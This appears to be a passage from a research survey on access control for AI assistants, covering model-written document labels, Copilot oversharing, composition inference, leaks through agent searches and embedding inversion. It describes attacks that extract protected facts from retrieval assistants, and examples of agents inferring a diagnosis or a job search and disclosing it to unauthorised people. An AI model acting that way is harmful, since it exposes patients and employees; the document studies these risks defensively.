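
A model could instead label each document once and leave individual requests to a gate. The gate would be predictable, but the model's labels would in effect set the access policy. *Privacy Conductor* tests this with 105 invented documents from a clinic and 24 people, including patients, doctors, nurses and billing staff. Pairing every person with every document gives 2,520 possible requests.

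The gate has six inputs. Three describe the requester: a role, the context in which that role applies, and the patients or other people assigned to the requester. The other three come from the document's label: its access list, its sensitivity level and the person it is about. The gate permits a request only if it passes all these checks:

1. The requester has an active role.
2. The role is valid in the current context, so a doctor doing administrative work can't use a doctor's access.
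3. The document's access list includes the role.
4. If the document is about someone and its sensitivity level requires an assignment, the requester is assigned to that person.

The second check lets the gate roughly account for purpose. Like other gates, it does not use the wording of the request as an input.

When a person wrote the labels, the gate permitted 259 requests and denied 2,261, exactly as the policy required. This confirms that the program applies its rules correctly, but not that the rules are good. The researchers then had six models write the labels and ran the same requests again. They tested one of the models both with and without extended thinking.

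| Labels written by | Sensitivity correct | Access list correct | Forbidden requests released | Permitted requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, without extended thinking | 83% | 57% | 44 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 39 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 |
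| GPT-5.4-nano | 82% | 69% | 16 | 36 |

GPT-5.4 got most of the access lists wrong but allowed only nine forbidden requests. This is partly because a list counted as correct only if it matched the original exactly, so one extra role made it wrong. Someone in that role could get the document only if they also passed the other checks, including any assignment check. GPT-5.4 also refused 100 legitimate requests, which would make the assistant frustrating to use. Every wrongful release came from an error in an access list rather than in a sensitivity label.

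Labels also varied between runs of the same model. When a model labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions changed. With Claude Opus 4.8, the number of wrongful releases ranged from 34 to 57, depending on which set of labels the gate used. A majority vote over five sets gave 33 wrongful releases for Opus 4.8 but 66 for Claude Sonnet 5, more than with any of Sonnet's individual sets. Claude models varied more than OpenAI's, but the comparison isn't fair because the researchers could reduce random variation only for some of the models.

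### Judging real HIPAA cases

The researchers also tested the models without a gate, asking them to judge 214 disclosures from court cases involving HIPAA. The cases came from *PrivaCI-Bench* (2025), a collection of legal cases and other material for testing whether models can apply privacy law. GPT-5.4-mini did best, agreeing with the courts' findings in 87.8% of cases. But it permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that HIPAA prohibited.

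The overall score is misleading because only 20 of the 214 cases were prohibited disclosures. A model that got every other case right but never answered "prohibited" would score 90.7%, which is better than GPT-5.4-mini. With so few prohibited disclosures, the true failure rate on them could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters.

The models had a description of each case but not the relevant HIPAA articles. *PrivaCI-Bench* found that supplying the applicable rules helped models judge compliance, while step-by-step reasoning and retrieval did not consistently help. With the right articles, the models might therefore have caught more of the prohibited disclosures.

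### What a document leaves open

*Privacy Conductor* argues that better models won't solve the labelling problem, because a document's content doesn't determine who may read it. Suppose two clinics hold identical mental-health notes. One lets nurses on the patient's care team read them, and the other allows only doctors. A model that sees only the note has no basis for giving the clinics different access lists, and any single list would be wrong for at least one of them. The correct list depends on a decision made by each clinic, which even a better model couldn't infer from the note.

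This argument is sound for a model that has only the document, but the prompt in the experiment also included a list of roles, an instruction to grant the minimum access necessary, and a rule that only doctors could read mental-health records. With this short policy, GPT-5.4-mini reproduced 80% of the access lists. The experiment therefore also measures how models fill gaps in written rules, such as who should read an insurance document that contains both clinical and financial details. A fuller policy would probably have improved the scores.

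If a policy covered every case, the model would have little to decide. In this collection, all documents of the same type had the same sensitivity level for 19 of the 21 types, so a program could have looked up the level of most documents by their type. Models would be more useful for describing records that have no reliable type or that mix several kinds of information.

The study is also limited because its documents are synthetic and come from one invented clinic, and because a single person wrote the correct labels. Another administrator might have chosen different access lists, so some of the models' "errors" could be reasonable disagreements. The study doesn't compare the models with a second person. This doesn't affect the finding that models changed their own answers, but it leaves open whether people would have been more consistent.

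People disagree about such questions. Human annotators who checked labels in Gupta and colleagues' benchmark agreed with 86.5% of those on whether a fact was appropriate for a task and 80.6% of those on who should have access to it. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025), models decided whether to grant permissions to mobile apps. Their general decisions agreed well with the majority of people, but decisions tailored to an individual matched that person's choice only 70.42% of the time. A phone's owner is entitled to make that choice, but a clinic needs one rule for everyone.

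For access to records, *Privacy Conductor* recommends that a model draft the description of each document, an accountable person approve the access list, and the gate enforce it. The researchers have not yet tested this arrangement. The clinic could reduce the work by approving one list for each type of document, which would take 21 decisions in this collection instead of 105. It would then review individually only the documents that don't fit a type.

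## Are the permissions that organisations already have correct?

Most organisations that install an assistant rely on their existing permissions instead of writing new access rules for it. Those permissions have built up over years as employees shared files, joined groups and changed jobs. A gate enforces them exactly, including any mistakes. If the permissions let the billing clerk open a folder of therapy notes, the gate will pass those notes to the assistant whenever they match the clerk's question.

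Correct permissions matter especially for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, because it searches so widely. It draws on emails, chats, calendars, meetings, and documents in SharePoint and OneDrive, where employees keep their own work files. Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks for organisations deploying Copilot.

### How permissions become too wide

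Suppose the clinic's office manager sets up a SharePoint site for the holiday rota and opens it to all staff. Two years later, a colleague saves a spreadsheet of sick leave there, with the reason for each absence. The file takes on the site's permissions, so all staff can read it, even though the colleague never decided to publish it. Microsoft described this pattern in 2024 guidance. People don't always check who has access to the site or folder where they save a file, and some would rather share with a large group than name individuals.

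SharePoint also makes wide sharing easy. A built-in group called "Everyone except external users" covers every employee, and a link for "people in your organization" works for any employee who receives it. An "anyone" link works without a login.

A folder normally inherits its permissions from its site, but someone can give it separate ones. If an administrator later restricts the site, that folder keeps its old, wider permissions. Microsoft lists this "broken inheritance" among the root causes of oversharing. Groups also cause oversharing, because anyone who joins a group gets access to everything that colleagues have ever shared with it.

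A receptionist who moves to billing may keep access to the front desk's files and forget about it, but Copilot will still search them, as TechTarget's *Understand Microsoft Copilot security concerns* points out.

### When files were hard to find

Wide permissions did less harm when finding a file took effort. Suppose ten of the clinic's 50,000 shared files are open to everyone but should be private. Someone opening files at random would need to open about 4,500 on average (50,001 / 11) to reach the first of the ten, which would take about 38 hours at half a minute each.

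Someone who snoops using ordinary search has to know what to search for. Syskit's *Oversharing and Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a handbook from a company that sells permission-management software, observes that Copilot removes this requirement. A user can ask about their own work and get an answer that draws on an overshared file. For example, a nurse who asks who can cover Friday's shift might learn why a colleague is on sick leave.

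In *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says permission systems relied on the assumption that "adding enough friction would deter overly curious humans". He adds that agents don't get frustrated or tired.

HIPAA and Article 25 of the GDPR require the clinic to limit who can access a record, even if nobody is likely to find it.

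### What Copilot shows, and how to limit it

Microsoft states that Copilot shows users only organisational data that they have permission to view. This rule is the access list function A(u, d) from the discussion of privacy law, so it does not depend on purpose.

Microsoft recommends "just enough access", meaning that each person can reach only the information their job requires. It offers several tools to achieve this. Some change who can open a file, while others change only what Copilot and company-wide search can find.

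| Remedy | What it does | Can someone with overly wide permissions still open the file directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Site access review | Asks a site's owner to remove excess access or justify it | Not once the owner removes their access |
| Restricted access control | Limits a site to a chosen group | Only if they belong to the group |
| Restricted SharePoint Search | Limits company-wide search and Copilot to approved sites, plus files the user already works with | Yes |
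| Restricted Content Discovery | Hides chosen sites from company-wide search and Copilot | Yes |
| Sensitivity label with a blocking policy | Stops Copilot from processing emails and files that carry the label | Yes |
| Sensitivity label with encryption | Locks the file to people with specified rights | Only if they have the right to view it |

An access review usually starts with a report. The reports in Microsoft's 2024 guidance covered sharing in the previous 28 days, so they would miss a forgotten link from 2017. A newer report covers permissions across the organisation and picks out large groups. Microsoft's *New permissions report available in SharePoint admin center* (2025) announced another, which lists every site that a given person can reach, directly or through a group. The clinic could run it for the billing clerk before giving the clerk Copilot.

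The administrator can then ask each site's owner to review the access. The owner is more likely than the administrator to know who needs the files, but some sites no longer have an owner.

Restricted SharePoint Search gives administrators time to review permissions by limiting search to a list of up to 100 approved sites. Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* gives the example of Alex, a marketing specialist at an invented company. Few people know about the company's budgeting site, so its owner never set proper permissions, and Copilot draws on it when Alex asks about budgets. Once an administrator restricts search and leaves the site off the list, Copilot no longer uses it to answer Alex.

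Alex's permissions haven't changed, though. He could still open the site if someone sent him its address, and a search within the site would still work. The tool in effect makes the site hard to find again, as it was before Copilot. It also makes Copilot less useful by giving it less material to draw on. Microsoft describes the tool as a short-term solution.

Microsoft (2026) announced in June that it would retire Restricted SharePoint Search by 31 January 2027 and would not transfer customers' settings to the replacement, Restricted Content Discovery. If an administrator does nothing, files that the old tool kept out of search may become discoverable again. Berry (2026), in *Restricted SharePoint Search Retiring Jan. 2027*, warns that the replacement may require extra licences, although organisations that pay for Copilot already have access to it.

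Under the old tool, a new site stays out of company-wide search until an administrator approves it. Under the replacement, Copilot can search the site until someone hides it. An organisation that forgets about a site is therefore less safe with the replacement, for the same reason that a gate is less safe if it admits documents without labels.

The replacement is stricter about the sites it does cover. In July, Microsoft (2026) extended it to files that a user has recently viewed, edited or shared. If the clinic hides its therapy site this way, Copilot can't use the notes to answer the clerk or to help the therapist who wrote them. This may be a sensible precaution, but it treats both users the same, and data discernment requires distinguishing between them.

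### The February 2026 error

A sensitivity label marks a file or email as, for example, "Confidential". An organisation can set a data loss prevention policy that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label. Office365ITPros, a site for Microsoft 365 administrators, tested such a policy with an email about an invented "Project Bunny" (*Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*, 2026). Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference to the project but couldn't disclose the contents.

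These policies didn't fully work for at least part of January and February 2026. Customers reported the problem on 21 January. In a notice dated 3 February (CW1226324), Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" that let Copilot Chat pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared to be unaffected. Microsoft was distributing a fix by 10 February.

In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said that Copilot Chat could return confidential emails that the user had written, from their own Drafts or Sent Items, but that nobody gained access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". In the clinic, the error might have let Copilot summarise a doctor's own confidential email for the doctor, but it would not have shown the email to the clerk.

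TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026) focused more on the kinds of material involved, such as legal memos and health information. It reported that the UK's National Health Service had flagged the issue internally and that Microsoft had not disclosed how many organisations it affected. The complaint is reasonable, because an organisation may have decided, or promised a client, that no AI would process certain text. But cleaning up permissions would not have prevented the February error, because the software failed to apply a correct policy. Oversharing is a different failure, in which the software works but the permission is wrong.

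### What the surveys measured

Three companies that sell tools for managing Microsoft 365 have published surveys on these problems: CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (2026), Syskit's *State of M365 governance report 2026* (2026) and ShareGate's *Nearly 1 in 3 Organizations Report AI-Driven Data Exposure Incidents* (2026).

| Sponsor | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|
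| CoreView | 279 IT, security and infrastructure decision-makers, 86% of them in the US | 66% had delayed or cancelled Copilot over concerns that AI could expose confidential SharePoint data |
| Syskit | 327 IT and security decision-makers at US and UK organisations with at least 500 employees | 43% had completed a thorough review of permissions and oversharing before deploying AI tools |
| ShareGate | 850 IT and security leaders in seven countries | 29% said AI tools had surfaced sensitive data that they shouldn't have accessed |

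CoreView's figure combines organisations that paused Copilot for a few weeks with those that abandoned it. HRD's *AI governance gap exposes sensitive Microsoft 365 data* reports that 93% of the organisations in ShareGate's survey had deployed Copilot at least partly, which suggests much wider use. For both figures to be true of the same organisations, at least 59% (66 + 93 − 100) must have delayed or cancelled Copilot and also deployed it. That is possible, because a company can postpone a launch and then go ahead, but differences in the samples and questions probably explain much of the gap.

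It is unclear what Syskit's 43% is a percentage of. Poireault (2026), in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*, describes it once as a share of respondents and once as a share of organisations with AI agents. Only 76% of the organisations surveyed had deployed or piloted an AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data. If the 43% is a share of everyone surveyed, up to 57% (43/76) of those organisations may have done the review first, in which case the headline that most organisations skipped it would be wrong.

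In the same Syskit survey, 41% of respondents had SharePoint sites open to all staff without restriction, and 35% said that former employees' files remained available to active users. Although 83% were confident that they knew exactly who could access sensitive data, only 4% could produce a full access report for an auditor within an hour.

Syskit also contrasts the 91% who were confident that AI would surface only content users are authorised to see with the 58% who admitted that confidential content was accessible to the wrong departments. Both groups could be right, although Syskit presents this as a gap between confidence and reality. If the permissions let sales staff open a redundancy plan, the software treats them as authorised to see it, so Copilot can show them the plan without breaking its rule.

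If the samples of about 300 people were random, these percentages would be within five or six points of the true figures. That margin doesn't cover the larger uncertainties, which are who chose to answer and how the sponsors worded the questions. All three sponsors benefit if readers conclude that their permissions need work. Still, IT managers have little obvious reason to invent weaknesses in systems they run, so the surveys are fair evidence that many of them know of oversharing and haven't fixed it.

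The surveys can't show how often an assistant has given an employee something they shouldn't have read, because nobody inspected the permissions or the assistant's answers. Syskit found that 90% of organisations had a confirmed or suspected incident in the past two years, with 39% having confirmed one. These figures cover any exposure from faulty settings or excess access in Microsoft 365, whether or not AI was involved.

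### Documented cases and anecdotes

Bargury told John that Zenity had seen "many cases" of agents revealing material information to employees who shouldn't have had access. He gave no names or numbers, and Zenity sells protection against such leaks. The TikTok in John's title is a comedy sketch in which Copilot helps an employee plan her goals and mentions that her job ends in February. Directions on Microsoft (2024), an analyst firm, reports that some organisations found Copilot returning sensitive information that they had not properly restricted, but doesn't name them.

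The February error is much better documented, because Microsoft confirmed it, but it didn't expose anyone else's files. The Federal Trade Commission's case against Ring, over employees' access to customers' videos, is closer to oversharing. It didn't involve an assistant, which supports the vendors' claim that the permissions were a problem before AI arrived.

Unlike the surveys, an independent audit could measure the amount of excess access separately from the amount that exposes information to anyone. To measure the first, an auditor could draw a random sample of files, ask each file's owner who should be able to read it, and compare the answer with the list of people who can. To measure the second, the auditor could put ordinary work questions to the assistant from several employees' accounts and count how many answers used a file that the owner had meant to keep from that employee.

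### Repairing permissions or checking answers

Syskit's handbook argues that correct permissions are the "best and only way" to make Copilot secure, and that every other tool is a stopgap or a refinement. Syskit sells permission repair, but the argument has merit because a corrected permission protects a file from exposure through Copilot, search and future AI agents, as well as from curious colleagues.

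Repairing permissions is slow, however. In CoreView's survey, 63% of organisations deferred or limited access reviews because they took too long, and 46% struggled to get employees to complete them. Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Revamps Purview Retention Policies for Copilot* therefore treats restricting what Copilot can search, until the organisation is ready to open up the rest, as the most important step in a deployment. This is compatible with Syskit's position if the restriction is temporary and somebody repairs the permissions in the meantime.

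The alternative is a need-to-know check on each answer. After the gate confirms that a user may open a document, another program, probably a model, checks whether the user needs the information for the task. This could keep a colleague's illness out of the answer to the nurse's question about Friday's shift, even though everyone can open the spreadsheet.

Such a check will sometimes block answers it should allow. Suppose the clinic's staff ask 1,000 questions a day and 20 of the answers would include something from an overshared file. A check that catches 80% of these stops 16 and misses four. If it also wrongly blocks 3% of the other 980 answers, staff lose about 29 useful answers a day. If the clinic then repairs its permissions so that only two answers a day would include overshared material, the same check stops one or two of them and still blocks about 30 useful answers.

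These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the check is most useful while permissions are bad. How often it wrongly blocks something matters as much as how often it catches a real problem, and the experiments on outgoing messages suggest that it will make fewer wrongful blocks if it is given what the user is trying to do.

A sensible order for the clinic would be to hide the most sensitive sites from Copilot immediately, then repair permissions, starting with sensitive files open to the largest groups. A need-to-know check could cover the remaining sites during the repairs. Afterwards, the clinic might keep the check for cases that permissions can't handle, such as a doctor who may read a whole record but needs only one line for a letter.

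The clinic would also need to keep the oversharing from returning. Microsoft suggests making sharing links work only for specific people by default and removing "Everyone except external users" from the menu staff use to share files. These changes take far less work than reviewing thousands of old permissions, and they address the habits that caused the oversharing.

### The cost of too little access

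Permissions can also be too narrow. If a nurse can't open the entry about a patient's falls, the patient may fall again. A need-to-know check can't correct this. If N(u, q, d) = 1 means that user u needs document d to answer question q, the assistant can use only

{d : A(u, d) = 1 and N(u, q, d) = 1}

which is never larger than the set of documents that the permissions already allow. Only a change to the permissions can give the nurse the missing entry.

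Access reviews of the kind Microsoft describes are unlikely to find such cases, because owners check whether existing access is too broad, and the nurse who lacks access isn't on their list. The clinic could learn more from access requests, which SharePoint can send to a site's owner. If nurses keep asking for the same records and the owner keeps agreeing, the rule for nurses is probably wrong.

Strict limits may also drive people to other tools. ITPro cites a report by the security company Netskope that almost a third of workers use AI covertly at work. If the clinic's assistant is no help, a nurse might paste a patient's notes into a public chatbot, where the clinic's permissions no longer apply.

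For urgent cases, the clinic could let the nurse open a blocked record after giving a reason, which a manager would check the next day. This protects patients only if somebody reads the log. In Syskit's survey, 99% of organisations had audit logging switched on, but only 27% actively reviewed the logs with alerts.

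## Does blocking a document protect the facts in it?

Suppose the clinic's office manager may see the total salary for any group of staff but not what any one person earns. The manager asks for the total for all ten nurses and gets $412,000, then asks for the total for all except Nadia and gets $371,000. Subtracting the two shows that Nadia earns $41,000, although the database never released her salary directly. Requiring at least five people in each group would not prevent this, because both groups are larger than that.

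The problem is much older than language models. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that anyone who gets accurate enough answers to enough statistical questions about a private database can reconstruct most of it. Access rules control which records a person may open, but that person may be able to infer other facts from those records.

### The mosaic effect

Pieces of information that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when somebody puts them together, which US intelligence officials call the mosaic effect. *Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk* (Rollings and Oard, 2025) gives an example. The US government twice released a classified 1987 message to Colin Powell, with different parts blacked out each time. One version mentioned a discussion of restructuring Egypt's debt. The other hid the references to Egypt but left in a question about whether American aircraft carriers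 in the Mediterranean were nuclear-powered. A newspaper had already reported that Egypt had let a nuclear-powered US Navy ship through the Suez Canal for the first time. Together, the two versions and the newspaper report suggest that the United States was considering debt relief in return for passage through the canal.

An assistant can do the same with a patient's records. Suppose the clerk is allowed to see appointments and prescriptions but not diagnoses. The clinic bills for both appointments and prescriptions, so the clerk asks why Patient 7's bills have gone up. The assistant finds weekly hour-long appointments and a repeat prescription for amitriptyline, which doctors use for both depression and nerve pain. It replies that the patient probably has depression. The gate worked as designed, since the clerk is allowed to open every record the assistant used.

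Neither clue proves much alone, but together they can amount to a diagnosis. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of patients have depression and each clue is ten times as common among them as among other patients. The odds of depression start at 1 to 9. One clue raises them to 10 to 9, a probability of about 53%. If the clues are independent, both together raise them to 100 to 9, or about 92%.

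*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) defines this risk by three conditions: the conclusion is sensitive, no single tool's result is enough to support it, and some combination of results is enough. In its example, an agent connects scattered traces of a user's activity, including a search about whether non-compete clauses are valid. It infers that the user may be looking for a job with a competitor and includes this in a report to the user's manager.

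Lahjouji and Colaco call such cases composition and distinguish them from inference based on a single response, such as inferring psychotherapy from a billing code. They conclude that checks on individual steps are least effective against composition. Labels that follow data can miss it too. If the doctor and the clerk may both see the appointment and the prescription, the intersection rule lets both see anything derived from them. Someone would have to write another rule that restricts the combination more than either part.

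### How much models can infer

To measure the risk, Rollings and Oard treated the answers to 4,000 questions as secrets. Each question draws on facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. They gave GPT-4o ten paragraphs per question, nine of which counted as already public. A censor could edit only the tenth, which contained some of the information needed for the answer.

GPT-4o worked out 2,370 of the secrets. Deleting one sentence from the tenth paragraph would have stopped it from working out 990 of these, but no single-sentence deletion would have stopped it from working out the other 1,380. GPT-4o may have learned some of those 1,380 in training rather than inferring them from the paragraphs. That would be less likely with a clinic's private records.

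It was also hard to tell which sentence to delete. When Rollings and Oard had GPT-4o choose, its choice worked in 54% of the preventable cases, no better than chance. A model designed for multi-step questions chose well in 94% of its own preventable cases. But a deletion that stops one model from inferring a fact may not stop another. Even when the researchers tried every sentence, the deletions that worked against GPT-4o prevented fewer than half of the specialised model's preventable inferences. So if a clinic removes a detail and its own assistant can no longer guess the diagnosis, a different model might still be able to.

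Facts can also leak to outsiders through an agent's web searches. For *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) built 1,001 research tasks, most of which combine a company's private files with public web pages. A second model, acting as an eavesdropper, saw only the searches. In one example, an agent searches twice for the 2020 traffic growth of a business called Lee's Market. It then includes the answer from a private file, 15%, in a search on another subject. The eavesdropper can conclude that Lee's Market's online traffic grew by 15%, although no document has left the company.

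A small model, Qwen3-4B, leaked at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of tasks. Training that penalised revealing searches reduced this to 6.5% and raised accuracy from 48.7% to 58.1%. Training for accuracy alone made the leaks worse, and privacy instructions in the prompt helped some models but not others. The eavesdropper saw every search, which would be unusual in practice, so Gurung and colleagues treat the setting as a stress test.

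### What most studies leave out

Most research on protecting retrieval systems does not measure whether protected facts get out. Liu and colleagues surveyed 118 papers and had 32 annotators sort each one by the main outcome it measured.

| Main outcome measured | Papers |
|---|---|
| Protected content in answers, or content an attacker reconstructs | 21 |
| A mathematical privacy limit or a change in the model's predictions | 6 |
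| Whether the system blocks a document or an answer | 26 |
| Whether an owner can detect that someone used their data | 18 |
| Resistance to tampering, or correct attribution of sources | 47 |

Of the 118 papers, only the 21 in the first row (17.8%) mainly measured disclosure or reconstruction of content. Only 16 modelled an authorised user as the attacker, which is the clinic's main concern because its clerk and nurse have real logins. Only 11 let an attacker ask several questions and adapt to the answers, while 51 allowed a single question. Most papers also used general question-answering data that contains little worth protecting. Because of these limits, the improvements that 92% of the papers reported are weaker evidence than they seem.

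In *SoK*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) reviewed 72 papers and found that many discussed data leakage, but few specified which kind of leak they were trying to prevent. The kind matters because a defence for the document store does not protect text that the model has already received.

### A filter that stops copying but not disclosure

Liu and colleagues tested how copying a text differs from revealing its facts. They used 192 documents, half from Wikipedia and half from scientific papers. They wrote three questions about each document and hid these from the attacker. For every request, a search gave the model the three best-matching documents. An output filter then removed any run of eight tokens that matched a protected document.

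The attacker was a program that was allowed three questions per document. It chose each new question based on the text the filter had let through and any refusals or gaps. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on 40 protected documents that the search had found.

| Defence | Documents with at least 20 tokens copied | Hidden facts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Output filter | 0.0% | 48.3% |
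| Output filter and an instruction to summarise | 0.0% | 39.2% |
| Output filter and a permission check before the model | 0.0% | 22.5% |

The filter stopped all copying of long passages, but the attacker still recovered almost half of the hidden facts. The attacker recovered 3.3% with one question and 5.0% with two. Nearly all the gain came with the third question, so the filter would have looked successful in a study that stopped after one.

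The 48.3% has a 95% interval of about 37% to 61%. The rate was 62.7% for Wikipedia articles and 24.4% for scientific papers, perhaps partly because the model already knew some of the Wikipedia facts. However, the scoring required exact answers, and in a separate comparison that method detected only about half of the responses in which human readers saw some of the source's content. The readers also found large differences between models, judging that 38.9% of filtered answers from Phi-4-14B revealed a substantial part of the source, compared with none of 18 from Qwen3-8B.

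The output filter acted on answers from a model that had already received the documents, so this experiment doesn't refute gates, which withhold forbidden documents from the model altogether. The 22.5% in the last row doesn't show that the permission check failed, because the test included documents that the user could consult but not quote, and the check correctly let those through. In a related test with correct labels, no forbidden document reached the model. When a user may draw on a document but should not learn everything in it, removing matching phrases from the answer gives poor protection, since the model can state the same facts in other words.

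### Text left behind in embeddings

A gate can also withhold a document from the model while the document's facts remain readable in the search index. Vec2Text, a program that turns embeddings back into text, starts with a guess and repeatedly revises it to bring its embedding closer to the stored one. In *Ghost Vectors* (2026), Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues applied Vec2Text to entries they had deleted from their own test databases. In ChromaDB, a widely used vector database, deletion hid 500 entries from searches but left all 500 embeddings intact in the index file.

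The program recovered 65.0% of patients' first names, 49.9% of surnames and 28.0% of diagnoses from 1,000 synthetic clinical records, but no dates of birth or medical record numbers. It also got 73.4% of patients' genders right, though guessing would get about half right. The surnames are better evidence because the program never produced a correct one from 200 random embeddings.

The attack barely worked on real hospital notes. On a scale from 0 to 1 for overlap with the original text, it scored between 0.005 and 0.009 on 100 intensive-care records, compared with 0.207 on Wikipedia articles. Liu and colleagues use this case to warn that if an attack fails on an unprotected system, its failure on a protected one is not evidence that the protection works. The weakness may be temporary. After Chakraborttii and colleagues trained the attack program on medical notes and improved its search for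 likely text, it scored 0.232 on records held out for testing.

The attacker needs access to the stored files, for instance through a stolen backup, so a nurse at a chat window couldn't carry out this attack. To prevent it, the researchers encrypted the deleted embeddings and destroyed the key, which took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 entries and reduced recovery to zero. However, the software has to destroy the key completely, and encrypted entries left in the index make searches somewhat less accurate. Neither encrypting the entries nor rebuilding the index changes copies already taken.

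Live entries need protection too. Liu and colleagues cite a method by Ye and colleagues that encrypts embeddings while preserving the distances between them, so that search still works. It reduced Vec2Text's score on a 100-point scale from 83 to 12. Adding random noise was less successful in Chakraborttii and colleagues' tests. Even with the smallest amount they tried, searches found only 55.8% of the right results. More noise ruined the search but hardly lowered the overlap score further, probably because the remaining overlap was common wording.

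### Noise and privacy budgets

Noise works better for totals. Suppose the database adds a random error of about $5,000 to each salary total. The error is little more than 1% of the total, so the result is still accurate enough for planning. When the manager subtracts one total from the other, the errors combine, so the estimate of Nadia's salary is typically wrong by about $7,000 (5,000 × √2). But if the database draws a new error each time, the manager can ask both questions 100 times and average the answers, which reduces the error to about $700.

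A privacy budget limits such repetition. Under differential privacy, which caps how much one record can affect an output, every answer uses some of the budget, measured in ε. In the simplest accounting, k answers at ε each use kε, and the system stops answering when the budget runs out.

Liu and colleagues' survey describes Private-RAG, a system by Wu and colleagues that gives each document its own privacy budget. It answered hundreds of questions at an ε of about 10, where the simplest accounting would have required about 1,000. An ε of 10 is still a weak guarantee, compared with 2 for VaultGemma.

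The system also permanently stops retrieving a document once its budget is used up, so the records people consult most would disappear first. A researcher looking for patterns across thousands of patients might accept that, but a doctor needs the assistant to keep finding a patient's note, even after a month of heavy use.

### Auditing repeated questions

The clinic could instead limit how many questions each person asks. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a limit of one question would have stopped almost all the disclosure, but nobody could do their job with an assistant that answers only one question. A more selective approach is to examine each question in light of earlier ones.

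Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested this on 119 scenarios in which several agents each hold one table that is harmless on its own. In one scenario, the first table links customer numbers to names, the second lists purchases and the third lists insurance claims. An attacker who queries all three learns that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and so may be worried about his heart. The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan of what to ask, so the test is close to a worst case. They also included harmless tasks that required combining tables, so the agents couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

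| What the agents consider before answering | Qwen3-32B: attacks stopped | Qwen3-32B: harmless tasks completed | GPT-5: attacks stopped | GPT-5: harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own data | 31.1% | 68.9% | 70.5% | 63.6% |
| Also sensitive combinations and past questions | 29.8% | 64.4% | 92.1% | 64.0% |
| Also what the questioner probably knows by now | 88.8% | 57.1% | 94.2% | 61.6% |
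| Shared question histories, with a veto for each agent | 86.5% | 70.2% | 88.0% | 66.3% |

When the Qwen agents considered only their own data, they stopped 31.1% of attacks, but 31.1% of harmless tasks also failed, so the agents apparently could not tell the two apart. Adding a history of questions made a large difference to GPT-5 but little to Qwen, so the history is useful only if the model can recognise where a series of questions is leading.

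Sharing histories gave Qwen the better balance, but about three in ten harmless tasks still failed. Patil and colleagues also used a single attacker. Two people working together could divide the questions between them and get past an audit that tracks each person separately. An audit that combines everyone's questions would need a central record of who asked about which patient, and the clinic would also have to protect that record.

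### Controlling the conclusion

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) argues that limiting a system's inputs can't fully control what it infers, and that an inferred claim needs its own access rules. Under such rules, the clinic's assistant would treat "Patient 7 has depression" as a diagnosis. Since the clerk may not see diagnoses, the assistant would leave the claim out of its answer, even if it had inferred the claim entirely from records the clerk may see. It could still explain that the bills rose because the patient had more appointments.

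The assistant would have to recognise such claims, and it would miss some, as models do when they decide what to include in a letter. This kind of rule also can't stop a clerk who knows what amitriptyline is for from looking up the appointments and the prescription and inferring the diagnosis. To prevent this, the clinic would have to remove one of the clues, for example by showing the prescription only as "medication, $12". The clerk could still prepare most bills, but not those for insurers that require the drug's name.
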